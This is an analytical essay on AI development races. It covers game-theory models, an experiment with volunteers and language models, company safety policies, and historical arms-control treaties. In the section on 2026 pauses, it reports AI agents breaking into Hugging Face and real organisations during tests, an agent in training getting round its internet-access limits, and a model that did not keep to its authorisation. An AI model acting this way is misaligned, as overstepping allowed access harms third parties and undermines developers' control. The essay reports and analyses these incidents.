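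The developers in this model tend to copy whoever earns more, rather than calculate their best strategy. In a population that is half safe and half unsafe, a safe developer wins half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one, or 0.25 of the prize on average. An unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, or 0.75 on average. Its speed multiplies this by 1.5, and its risk of a setback, *p*, multiplies it by 1 − *p*. Safe behaviour therefore spreads only if 1.125(1 − *p*) is less than 0.25, that is, if *p* is above about 0.78.

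When the risk of a setback is between 33 and 78 per cent, developers act unsafely even though they would all earn more by acting safely. Above 78 per cent, they act safely without being forced to. Below 33 per cent, Han and colleagues argue, forcing them to act safely would do harm, because they all gain from speed. That argument counts only the developers' earnings, and if a setback also hurt bystanders, safety would be worth enforcing at lower risks.

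When the prize is far off, the payoffs from each round matter more and the mismatch can reverse, with developers taking more care than is good for them. In the model, it is then better to encourage risk-taking.

In the original game, any developer can meet any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) gives a few developers many rivals and most developers only a few. This made unsafe behaviour rarer at almost all settings, whereas a regular grid in which every developer had four rivals made hardly any difference. A regulator might therefore achieve a lot by influencing the companies with the most rivals. But the leading AI developers all compete with one another, which is closer to the original game.

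### What the volunteers did

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, turned the game into an online experiment. Each participant ran an imaginary company against one other person. A safe choice moved the company 1 step and an unsafe choice moved it 1.5. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so races lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and a tie split the prize. The players also earned a few points in every round:

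| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player is safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player is unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the player's share of unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. This maximum was the only rule that differed between the three groups.

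Under these rules, a player loses little by being slightly less careful than a rival. The table below gives a player's average earnings in a nine-round race against an opponent who always plays safe.

| Player's choices | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always unsafe | 109 | 49 | 12 |

One unsafe choice wins the whole prize instead of half and adds at most a 10 per cent chance of losing everything. The rival can respond by making an unsafe choice too.

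The researchers recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. Their main analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions. From the second round on, participants acted unsafely 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time at both 60 and 90 per cent.

Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that people would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, but the difference was negligible (0.03 standard deviations). They also expected people's taste for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict unsafe choices, but it did not.

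They added the 10 per cent group after seeing these results. It was less careful than each of the other groups by about a third of a standard deviation, a barely statistically significant difference. But they ran the groups at different times with rather different people. South Africans made up 69 per cent of the 10 per cent group and 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group. The differences between groups were no longer significant after adjusting for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk.

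The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival's previous choice. If the rival had just been unsafe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 to 2.3 times as high, depending on the analysis. For someone who would otherwise be unsafe half the time, that means a chance of 65 to 70 per cent. In another analysis, planned in advance, which accounted for some pairs being less careful than others throughout, the effect was about half as large and just short of statistical significance. People who were unsafe in the first round also tended to be somewhat less careful later.

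The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just been safe, each extra step a player was ahead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. That result was barely significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out first-round choices. When the player had just been unsafe, being ahead went with more unsafe choices, which is unsurprising because players get ahead by making unsafe choices.

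Even if falling behind clearly affected players' choices, fear would not have to be the reason. Setbacks affect only winners, so a player who expects to lose can collect the higher payments for unsafe choices at no risk. By contrast, an AI company that is behind can still be harmed by its own accidents.

Every pair in the experiment competed for a prize, so the experiment can't show how much carelessness the competition caused. Measuring that would require a second group playing the same game for a prize that didn't depend on beating anyone. The game would also need setbacks that hurt other people, since such harm is a large part of the worry about AI.

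### Language models in the same race

In August 2026 Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, put language models in the same two-player game, with each model playing against a copy of itself. These are the shares of unsafe choices in the first five rounds for people and six of the seven models:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
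| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% |

The averages don't show how players responded to risk or to their rivals. Claude Opus 5 chose the unsafe option almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, so its choices changed with the risk much more than people's did. GPT-5.4-nano had nearly the same average as people, but its choices followed the rival's previous move far less closely than theirs did.

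People also differed more from one another. Pham and colleagues sorted all the races into eleven common patterns of play. The races people played fell into all eleven, whereas 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's fell into three mostly safe patterns. A researcher who used copies of one model to simulate a group of executives would therefore see too little disagreement.

Instructions that described the company's chief as very willing to take risks, rather than very cautious, raised the models' rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. By contrast, people's measured taste for risk barely predicted how they played. If a company let AI agents make decisions in a real race, the wording of their instructions might matter more than the choice of model.

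The language models did not become steadily less safe as the number of players in a race rose from three to four to five. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent. However, adding players also changed the payments, so these figures are a poor test of the theoretical models in which more companies mean more danger.

It isn't clear how well any of the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this thoroughly only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that is not in the table. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out the state of the race after a move only 22 per cent of the time and the expected earnings 17 per cent. Its behaviour also depended on the story used to present the game, even when the rules were identical. It was never unsafe in a story about technology companies, but was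 unsafe up to a third of the time in other stories. The larger models may well understand more, but a low rate of unsafe choices in this game is not evidence that a model is safe in general.

### Tabletop exercises

Tabletop exercises are richer and much less controlled. In Intelligence Rising, participants play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, and decide over several simulated years what to build and whether to cooperate. Its facilitators, drawing on 43 games held over four years, report that races made the simulated world less stable and that players usually needed international cooperation to avoid a catastrophe. Players often reached agreements but had trouble making them last.

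The evidence that real governments would behave this way is weak. The facilitators wrote the rules that decide how dangerous AI is and what an agreement can achieve, so when racing ends badly in a game, the result partly reflects what they already believed. Participants risk nothing, and many come because they are already worried about AI. The lessons are based largely on what facilitators remember, and nobody ran the same game without the competition.

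Small changes to a scenario can also reverse the result. In one exercise with rules from the AI Futures Project, an unusually capable and worried American government led an international pause, and humanity won easily. In another, the Chinese government had those qualities but less leverage over the other players, and the AIs won easily. Two games prove very little, but they are a reason to ask who in the real world has enough influence to make others stop.

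Participants in RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises play the senior officials who would advise an American president after a sudden AI crisis. Such exercises are better for exposing gaps in a government's plans than for predicting what it would do.

### Looser promises

AI companies have rewritten some of their safety promises to account for rivals. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pausing if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

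Anthropic's promise used to apply whatever rivals did, but now depends on the company's position in the race. The 2013 model suggests that when teams know each other's capabilities, close races are the most dangerous. Those are the races in which Anthropic would now keep going. But the company might never have kept a promise to stop alone, and if so, the new policy gives outsiders a more accurate idea of what to expect.

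OpenAI made a similar change in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025). If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

This resembles the volunteers' habit of answering one unsafe choice with another, although the clause permits OpenAI to lower its standards without requiring it to. The last condition could be a weak safeguard because, if a rival's model already helps people build weapons, each further model that does so adds less to the total danger. OpenAI could then more easily conclude that its own release made little difference.

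The same month, the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that staff and outside testers now had only days to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4, released in 2023. People familiar with the testing blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that it had made the process more efficient, partly by automating tests. Both explanations could be true. Automation can repeat known tests quickly, but it helps less with finding dangers nobody thought to test for.

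### Pauses and a shelved release

In the summer and autumn of 2026, companies also held back work that they were free to continue.

| Announced or reported in 2026 | What the company held back | What had gone before |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI paused internal work on GPT-6 Astra that did not meet stricter controls | It could not rule out that the model had reached its "Critical" level of risk |
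| 18 August | OpenAI stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face |
| 31 August | Anthropic halted outside hacking tests and paused riskier training environments for several weeks | Its models had broken into three real organisations during tests |
| By 25 September | OpenAI paused most work in which its most capable models used tools | An agent in training had got round limits on its internet access |
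| 28 September | OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do |

OpenAI describes the August measures in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic describes its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). News agencies disagree about what led to the September pause. The Press Trust of India linked it to the agent in training, which had contacted an outside chatbot on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer.

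Reuters relayed the Wall Street Journal's report of the shelved release in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said his company had also delayed a model over safety and security concerns, but he implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down.

These measures delayed the companies, but not by much. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, within a month of the first pause. By December AISI had tested the shelved model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and found it much faster at hacking than GPT-6 Astra. Holding back one version therefore did not stop OpenAI's models from becoming more capable.

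OpenAI paused its work even though Anthropic had launched a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, only days earlier, on 22 September. No agreement required the pause, and OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. These events don't fit the simplest picture of a race, in which nobody slows down unless everyone does.

### What could explain these decisions

Competition is the most natural explanation for the looser promises, because both policies explicitly mention rivals. But a company that wants to drop a promise for other reasons has an incentive to blame its competitors. Anthropic may have found its old thresholds hard to measure, or concluded that nobody else would adopt them. Testing could be shorter because of better tools, a wish to save money, or a belief that the new models were not much more dangerous than the old ones.

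Nearly every pause came soon after a model had done something its developer had not intended, so incidents explain the timing of the pauses best. The pauses could also have served the companies' own interests. A company whose agents escape from its test environment may face lawsuits and can't trust its training results. A model that exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, because a bank won't give access to its accounts to an agent that might do more than it was asked to. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra could be ordinary quality control of the kind that Tsoy's model predicts.

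Pressure from regulators may also have contributed. On 30 September an official of the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. If OpenAI knew about the investigation in August, a voluntary pause would have been an easy way to look responsible. Concern about regulators is hard to separate from concern about reputation, since the attack was already public when OpenAI found out that its agents were probably to blame.

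These causes can act together, and they would leave different traces:

| If this mattered most | One would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Competition | Tests get shorter when a rival is about to release a model, and pauses end early when a rival catches up |
| Incidents | Companies pause after accidents that stay private as well as after public ones |
| Regulators | Companies slow down when an investigation begins, even without a new accident |
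| Cost | Companies cut the most expensive tests first, and pause the work that is cheapest to interrupt |
| Reputation | Pauses follow news coverage more closely than they follow the seriousness of the accident |

The companies hold most of the necessary data. For each model, outsiders would need the dates testing began and ended, the tests the company planned but did not run, and the release date it originally planned. A fall in testing from 60 days to 20 would be fairly reassuring if the company still ran every planned test, but alarming if it dropped half of them. Outsiders would also need a list of accidents, including those the public never heard about. The Federal Trade Commission may be able to demand such records, and companies could publish much of this information without revealing how their models work.

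Rivals' reactions would also be informative, because the models differ on whether other companies slow down when one does. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra was not a lasting commitment, but it removed a competitor's product from the autumn's releases at short notice. Researchers could compare the dates that Anthropic and Google had planned before 28 September for their next releases with the actual dates, which would give a first indication of which models are right. Researchers would need to make the same comparison for several delays, because a single release can slip for reasons unrelated to a rival.

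## Arms races that were restrained and arms races that were not

Governments have tried to restrain arms races for more than a century, while AI companies' pauses go back only a few months. Many of the government files are now open, and five attempts between 1906 and 1972 are among the best documented.

### Battleships, 1906–12

In February 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which carried ten heavy guns, while most earlier battleships had four. It made every older battleship look obsolete, including Britain's own, which gave Germany a chance to catch up. In 1908 Germany raised its building rate to four large ships a year.

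British ministers suspected that Germany was also collecting guns and armour in advance so that it could build faster than it admitted. In March 1909 they warned Parliament that Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts by spring 1912. The Admiralty wanted six new ships and the Treasury's allies in the cabinet offered four, but after a public outcry Britain ordered eight. In spring 1912 Germany had nine dreadnoughts. The British foreign secretary had suggested that each country's naval attachés visit the other's shipyards, which might have settled the matter, but the visits never happened.

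In February 1912 the British war minister, Lord Haldane, went to Berlin to seek a deal. Germany was willing to slow its next naval building programme if Britain promised to stay neutral in a European war. Britain would promise only not to join an unprovoked attack on Germany, because a broader promise could have left France to fight alone. The talks failed within weeks.

The race slowed soon afterwards anyway. Germany could not outbuild Britain and wanted more money for its army, so it behaved rather like the follower that drops out of a patent race. When war broke out in 1914, Britain had 29 dreadnoughts and Germany 17.

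### The Washington Naval Treaty, 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan all planned larger battleships that they could barely afford. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the three countries scrap 66 ships, some of them still under construction.

The treaty of February 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. New battleships could not exceed 35,000 tons, and with a few exceptions nobody could start one for ten years. Japan had wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage, but American codebreakers had read its instructions and knew it would settle for 60. In return, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications in much of the western Pacific. That made it harder for them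 to attack Japan, so a smaller Japanese fleet was enough for defence.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but set no limit on how many a country could have. The navies began building cruisers of exactly that size. A conference in 1927 failed because Britain wanted about 70 cruisers, many of them small, to protect its trade routes, while the Americans preferred fewer and larger ones. The US Congress authorised another 15 cruisers in 1929. The United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit cruiser numbers in 1930, but Japan gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving the treaty system, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

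### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan to control atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic operations, from uranium mines to the plants that made bomb material. The officials and scientists who had drafted the original version thought inspection alone would fail, because inspectors would have to guess what a country meant to do with its plant. If no country was allowed its own plant, finding one would be enough to prove a violation.

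Baruch added that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs, of which it had about nine, once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the bomb and destroying existing ones first, and setting up controls later. Each government was asking the other to take the larger risk first. At the end of the year, ten members of the UN commission voted for the American plan and two abstained. One of the two was the Soviet Union, and the plan was useless without its agreement. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

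### SALT I and the ABM Treaty, 1972

By the late 1960s both superpowers were building missile defences, which threatened to make retaliation less certain. The ABM Treaty of May 1972 limited each side to two defended sites with 100 interceptors at each, and they later reduced the limit to one site. A five-year agreement from the same Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) froze land-based missile launchers at 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union. The Americans accepted the lower number partly because they had more bombers and were ahead in fitting several warheads to one missile.

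Neither agreement limited warheads. The United States put three warheads on each of its 550 Minuteman III missiles, so those permitted launchers carried 1,650. The Soviet Union later put up to ten on each of its largest missiles.

*The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) argues that the Nixon administration used the ABM Treaty to pursue disarmament, stability and American advantage at the same time. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020) argues that the superpowers used Cold War arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance as well as to promote stability. If so, the agreements depended on a shared interest in preserving that dominance as well as on fear of war.

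The ABM Treaty survived at least one serious violation and lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to demolish the radar. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, complains that the United States is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. American pressure worked in this case, though it took six years, and the radar never became part of a nationwide missile defence.

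### The Biological Weapons Convention, 1972

President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969. His advisers thought the weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal, and that American research might show poorer countries how to make them. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, bans their development, production and stockpiling. It has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of breaking the convention can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

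The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that also made vaccines and medicines. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Western officials had suspicions but little proof until a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

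### The cases compared

| Case | What rivals tried to limit | Could outsiders count it? | Could they see cheating? | How useful the weapon seemed | How long restraint lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anglo-German race | Battleships | Yes | Mostly, though not stored guns and armour | Vital to Britain, and a route to world power for Germany | No agreement |
| Washington Treaty | Battleships and aircraft carriers | Yes | Yes, apart from small excesses in weight | Very useful but ruinously expensive | Almost 15 years |
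| Baruch Plan | All dangerous atomic work | Only with access to Soviet territory | Only with access to Soviet territory | Possibly decisive | No agreement |
| SALT I and ABM Treaty | Missile launchers and interceptors | Yes, by satellite | Yes | Launchers vital, interceptors doubtful | 30 years for interceptors, none for warheads |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Biological weapons | No | Hardly | Little use to the United States, a lot to the Soviet Union | None in the Soviet Union |

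In the two cases where restraint lasted, outsiders could count what the treaty limited and would see serious cheating before it changed the balance of power. Both sides also had a strong reason to save money on the weapon or doubted that it would work. When states limited one weapon, they shifted some of their competition to others, to cruisers in the 1920s and to warheads in the 1970s.

In *Why Arms Control?*, Wolfsthal (2020) says that verified agreements arguably stopped the nuclear race from getting worse. The claim is hard to test because nobody knows how many missiles and interceptors the superpowers would have built without the agreements.

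### Why inspection is hard to accept

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why two rivals so seldom agree to cut their forces in step, when doing so could save money and keep the same balance of power. They note that the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016.

Coe and Vaynman argue that rivals may fail to agree on arms limits because inspections thorough enough to reveal cheating may also reveal how to attack. Inspectors who look everywhere for banned weapons also learn where the permitted ones are and how well they are guarded. The usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, is incomplete in their view, because a government could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. If inspections had no other effect, a deal would be possible however tempting it was to cheat, since the rival would find out at once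 and respond just as it would have without a deal.

Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, particularly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that had hidden the programmes. That office also protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to have overthrown, and the CIA had put its own people on earlier inspection teams. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

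Coe and Vaynman's model can be used to calculate how good monitoring must be for a state to keep a deal. In an example with invented numbers, keeping the deal is worth 10 more to the state than having no deal. A secret weapons programme costs 1 a year and has a 10 per cent chance each year of producing a weapon, which would be worth 50 more than having no deal. Without discounting later years, cheating for one year has an expected gain of 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 4. The state loses the 10 if the weapon works, because its rival then learns of it, or if monitors catch the programme first. If they catch an unfinished programme with probability *t*, the expected loss is 10 × (0.1 + 0.9*t*). The state keeps the deal if this loss is at least 4, so *t* must be at least a third.

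| Secret programme | Chance of detection needed each year |
|---|---|
| 10% chance of success, weapon worth 50 | 33% |
| 10% chance of success, weapon worth 100 | 89% |
| 20% chance of success, weapon worth 50 | 88% |

Suppose that inspections good enough to catch more than 60 per cent of secret programmes would also reveal so much to the rival that it would do better to attack than to keep the deal. Then the first programme in the table can be controlled with any detection rate between 33 and 60 per cent, but the other two can't be controlled. If satellites and spies could already catch 90 per cent of secret programmes without inspections, all three deals would be possible.

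### How well the theory fits

The Washington Treaty fits the theory well, at least for battleships. Battleships took years to build, usually in plain view, and the Admiralty thought inspectors unnecessary. Armies and air forces were harder to monitor, because conscripts could return from civilian life and factories could switch from airliners to bombers. This would have required inspectors, as it had in Germany after 1919. Britain refused inspections, partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material were, and France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it.

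The theory doesn't explain why the treaty didn't limit the number of cruisers, since spies could count cruisers almost as easily as battleships. Britain and the United States couldn't agree on a limit because they needed different kinds of fleet. The theory is even worse at explaining why Britain and Germany failed to reach an agreement. They could have counted each other's battleships in 1912 much as five countries did in 1922, but Britain would not accept Germany's terms. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues more generally that one has to ask why adversaries would negotiate at all before asking how they could enforce an agreement.

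SALT I is stronger evidence for the theory because it can be compared with a similar proposal that failed. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the number of missiles, with inspections, but no agreement followed. Coe and Vaynman attribute the later success to satellites, which had become good enough to replace inspectors. Satellites could detect silos and submarines but not missiles in storage, so the negotiators limited launchers. Warheads inside a missile's nose cone were even harder to count, which is one reason the agreement did not limit them, though the Americans also wanted to keep their lead in warheads.

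Inspecting atomic plants would have required access to Soviet territory, so the Baruch Plan's failure is what the theory predicts. According to a 1951 CIA report, the United States faced the same problem, because more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide anything but would also expose more American secrets. But Stalin had ordered a crash programme in 1945 to build a bomb, and he might have refused the plan even if inspections had carried no risk.

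The Biological Weapons Convention is an awkward case for the theory, under which states shouldn't make a deal they can't monitor. They made this one because the Americans had already given up the weapons and thought they were losing little. The theory better explains why the Soviet Union then cheated, since it had a strong temptation to do so and little fear of being caught. After the Cold War the United States passed up a chance to press for routine inspections. In their history of the Soviet programme, Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas say it did so mainly to protect its own biodefence work.

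### What famous cases leave out

Anyone can support a theory of arms races by choosing the right well-known cases. These usually involve great powers that left good records, and a dramatic success or failure. Historians pay less attention to weapons that governments quietly decided not to build. Treaties are also easiest to sign when nobody much wants the weapon, as the United States' low regard for biological weapons suggests, so a treaty's survival doesn't show that it restrained anyone.

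In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe reduce this problem by examining 24 military technologies, which they intend as a complete list for the modern era. They group the technologies by the two features they think make arms control difficult.

| | Few other uses | Used throughout the economy and armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles: the best prospects for agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with little intrusive inspection |
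| **Military use is hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intensive inspection | Cyber weapons, drones and space weapons: almost no agreements |

States can tolerate nuclear inspections partly because a nuclear plant contains few unrelated secrets. Vaynman and Volpe's study is a broader test than five case studies, but they still had to judge how to classify each technology, and they don't claim that technology alone decides the outcome.

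### How far the comparison with AI holds

Governments ordered the battleships and missiles, but private companies develop frontier AI. That makes an agreement harder, since a government would have to control companies that want to stay ahead of each other as well as of foreign rivals. But it could make inspection easier. Coe and Vaynman expect inspection to be less dangerous at civilian sites that contain few military secrets. This advantage will shrink as AI companies do more work for armies and intelligence services, and companies would still worry about their trade secrets.

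The signatories of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty could watch a rival scrap a battleship, but nobody can prove that a government has deleted every copy of an AI model, because software is easy to copy. A stolen or published model is more like a culture of bacteria, which can be kept in a freezer and regrown. This is a serious objection to any treaty that depends on destroying existing models, but a weaker one to a treaty that limits the training of new ones.

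AI's civilian value is much greater than that of any weapon in the five cases. Coe and Vaynman point out that the powers of the 1920s could have made armies easier to monitor by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Nobody would have accepted losing civilian vehicles. A ban on all large AI models would similarly be easier to verify than a ban on military uses, but it would take useful products away from hospitals and businesses. A limit on only the largest training runs would take away fewer of these products, though somebody would have to set the threshold.

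Chips and large data centres are the most promising things to count. A few factories make nearly all the advanced chips, many of them in Taiwan, and a large data centre needs so much power and cooling that satellites can find it. But satellite images don't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Satellite images had a similar limit in 1972, when they could be used to count missile launchers but not the warheads each one carried.

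Algorithms can't be counted, and better ones let each chip do more. Suppose a treaty limits a developer to 100 units of computing power a year, while better algorithms every year halve the amount needed for a given result. After three years, 100 units would do what 800 would have done at the start. To keep the original limit on capability, the parties would have to agree on how fast algorithms were improving and cut the allowance to 12.5 units. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect such improvements to let developers build superintelligence (AI far beyond human abilities) on widely available hardware in the long run.

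### Is the nuclear analogy useful?

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a state project to build superintelligence would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the ordinary economy. That would put it with long-range missiles in Vaynman and Volpe's table, as the easiest kind of technology to control. They could be right if a government concentrated its chips and scientists in a few guarded sites, like those of the Manhattan Project. But companies now develop their most capable models for sale, in data centres that also serve customers. While that continues, AI belongs nearer to cyber weapons in the table.

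Other writers think the comparison conceals the main danger. Katja Grace's 2023 *Time* article *AI Is Not an Arms Race* argues that a country can hope to win an ordinary arms race, but if people lose control of advanced AI, everyone may lose, including the country that built it first. Unlike a nuclear bomb, advanced AI could have aims of its own. The risk of losing control is a good reason not to assume that being ahead makes a country safe, but nuclear history may still help in designing inspections.

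Rendall and colleagues accept part of the analogy. They see being overtaken and starting a war as familiar dangers of arms races, and losing control of AI as a new one. They also warn that proposals for an international monopoly on advanced AI, modelled on the Baruch Plan, face some of the obstacles that have long hindered international control of atomic energy. AI may add another obstacle, because governments can't count its capabilities as they count planes or missiles, and so may disagree about who is ahead and what a fair limit would be.

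The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet land-based missiles of intermediate range is a more encouraging precedent. The Americans first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but then realised that they didn't want Soviet inspectors in their most sensitive factories. One Soviet factory made a permitted missile that looked much like a banned one, so the Americans developed a sensor for the factory gate that could tell the two apart without revealing the permitted missile's design. A comparable device for AI would confirm how much computing power a data centre was using to train a model without revealing the model or the data. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, but no government has yet relied on one for its security.

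## The cases for keeping a lead, deterring rivals and agreeing to slow down

Governments can't yet verify a limit on AI development, and strategists disagree about what to do in the meantime. Some want the United States to stay far enough ahead that it can be careful without losing its lead. Others think rivals can hold each other back by threatening sabotage. Still others think rivals should develop ways to verify a limit and then agree on one. Many people combine these positions. Dario Amodei, for instance, wants both a longer American lead and an agreement with China.

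### Keeping a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave an early statement of this case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that a country with a healthy lead could give up part of it to get safety right. The argument has four premises:

1. If the United States stopped, a rival (usually China) would develop the technology anyway.
2. The world would be worse off if that rival got there first.
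3. A lead lets the United States slow down and still stay in front.
4. The United States would use the extra time to make AI safer.

**A rival would build it anyway.** If the US slowed down, China would probably continue, but more slowly. Chinese companies learn a lot from American ones, partly through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. That should put them about 13 months ahead, but distillation cuts the lead by about half. Rendall and colleagues add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. A slower rival may still build it eventually, so the premise could hold. But if Chinese progress depends partly on American progress, an American slowdown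 would also delay China.

One argument for keeping a lead is that a rival's victory would be worse. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to give a decisive military advantage, "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". Anthropic argues that democracies must lead because the Chinese Communist Party is the regime most able to use advanced AI to entrench authoritarian rule.

Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026) objects that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. Bauschard asks how a slightly better model would produce military domination when factories, energy and alliances matter too. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* criticises the assumption that an army could deploy each new capability almost at once. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also doubts that the winner could completely dominate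 the losers. These are good reasons to think domination unlikely, but a government may still want to guard against it. Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues.

Katzke and Futerman accept that superintelligence could give a country a decisive military advantage, and argue that this makes racing to build it self-defeating. If American superintelligence could disable China's nuclear deterrent, China would have a reason to attack the data centres and chip factories before the project was finished, and might judge that a limited attack would not lead to nuclear war. An AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the country that built it if that country lost control of it. Even if the country kept control, the few people in charge of the AI would have unprecedented power at home.

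They allow that a rival might not go to war in three cases: if it did not understand what was at stake, if the project stayed secret, or if it thought it could win the race. The third case implies a close race, in which an American victory is far from certain. One reply is that a lead could bring a lasting advantage well short of domination, which would give China less reason to attack. But coming second would then also be less terrible, and avoiding it would justify fewer risks.

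**A lead gives a country time to slow down.** Amodei has said that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead. The table shows how long the United States could keep to a slower pace before China caught up, if it started seven months ahead. In the first case, China carries on at full speed. In the second, slower American progress cuts China's speed to 60 per cent of that, an invented figure.

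| American speed | China at full speed | China at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 35 months | China never catches up |
| 50% | 14 months | 70 months |
| 0% (a pause) | 7 months | 12 months |

If China carries on at full speed, the extra time for safety research is the same in every row. For example, 14 months at half speed produce the progress that would otherwise take seven, so researchers gain seven months, the length of the lead. If China slows down too, researchers can gain much more time.

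In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He writes that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. But Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. They couldn't delay for two years and stay ahead unless their lead grew or China slowed down as well.

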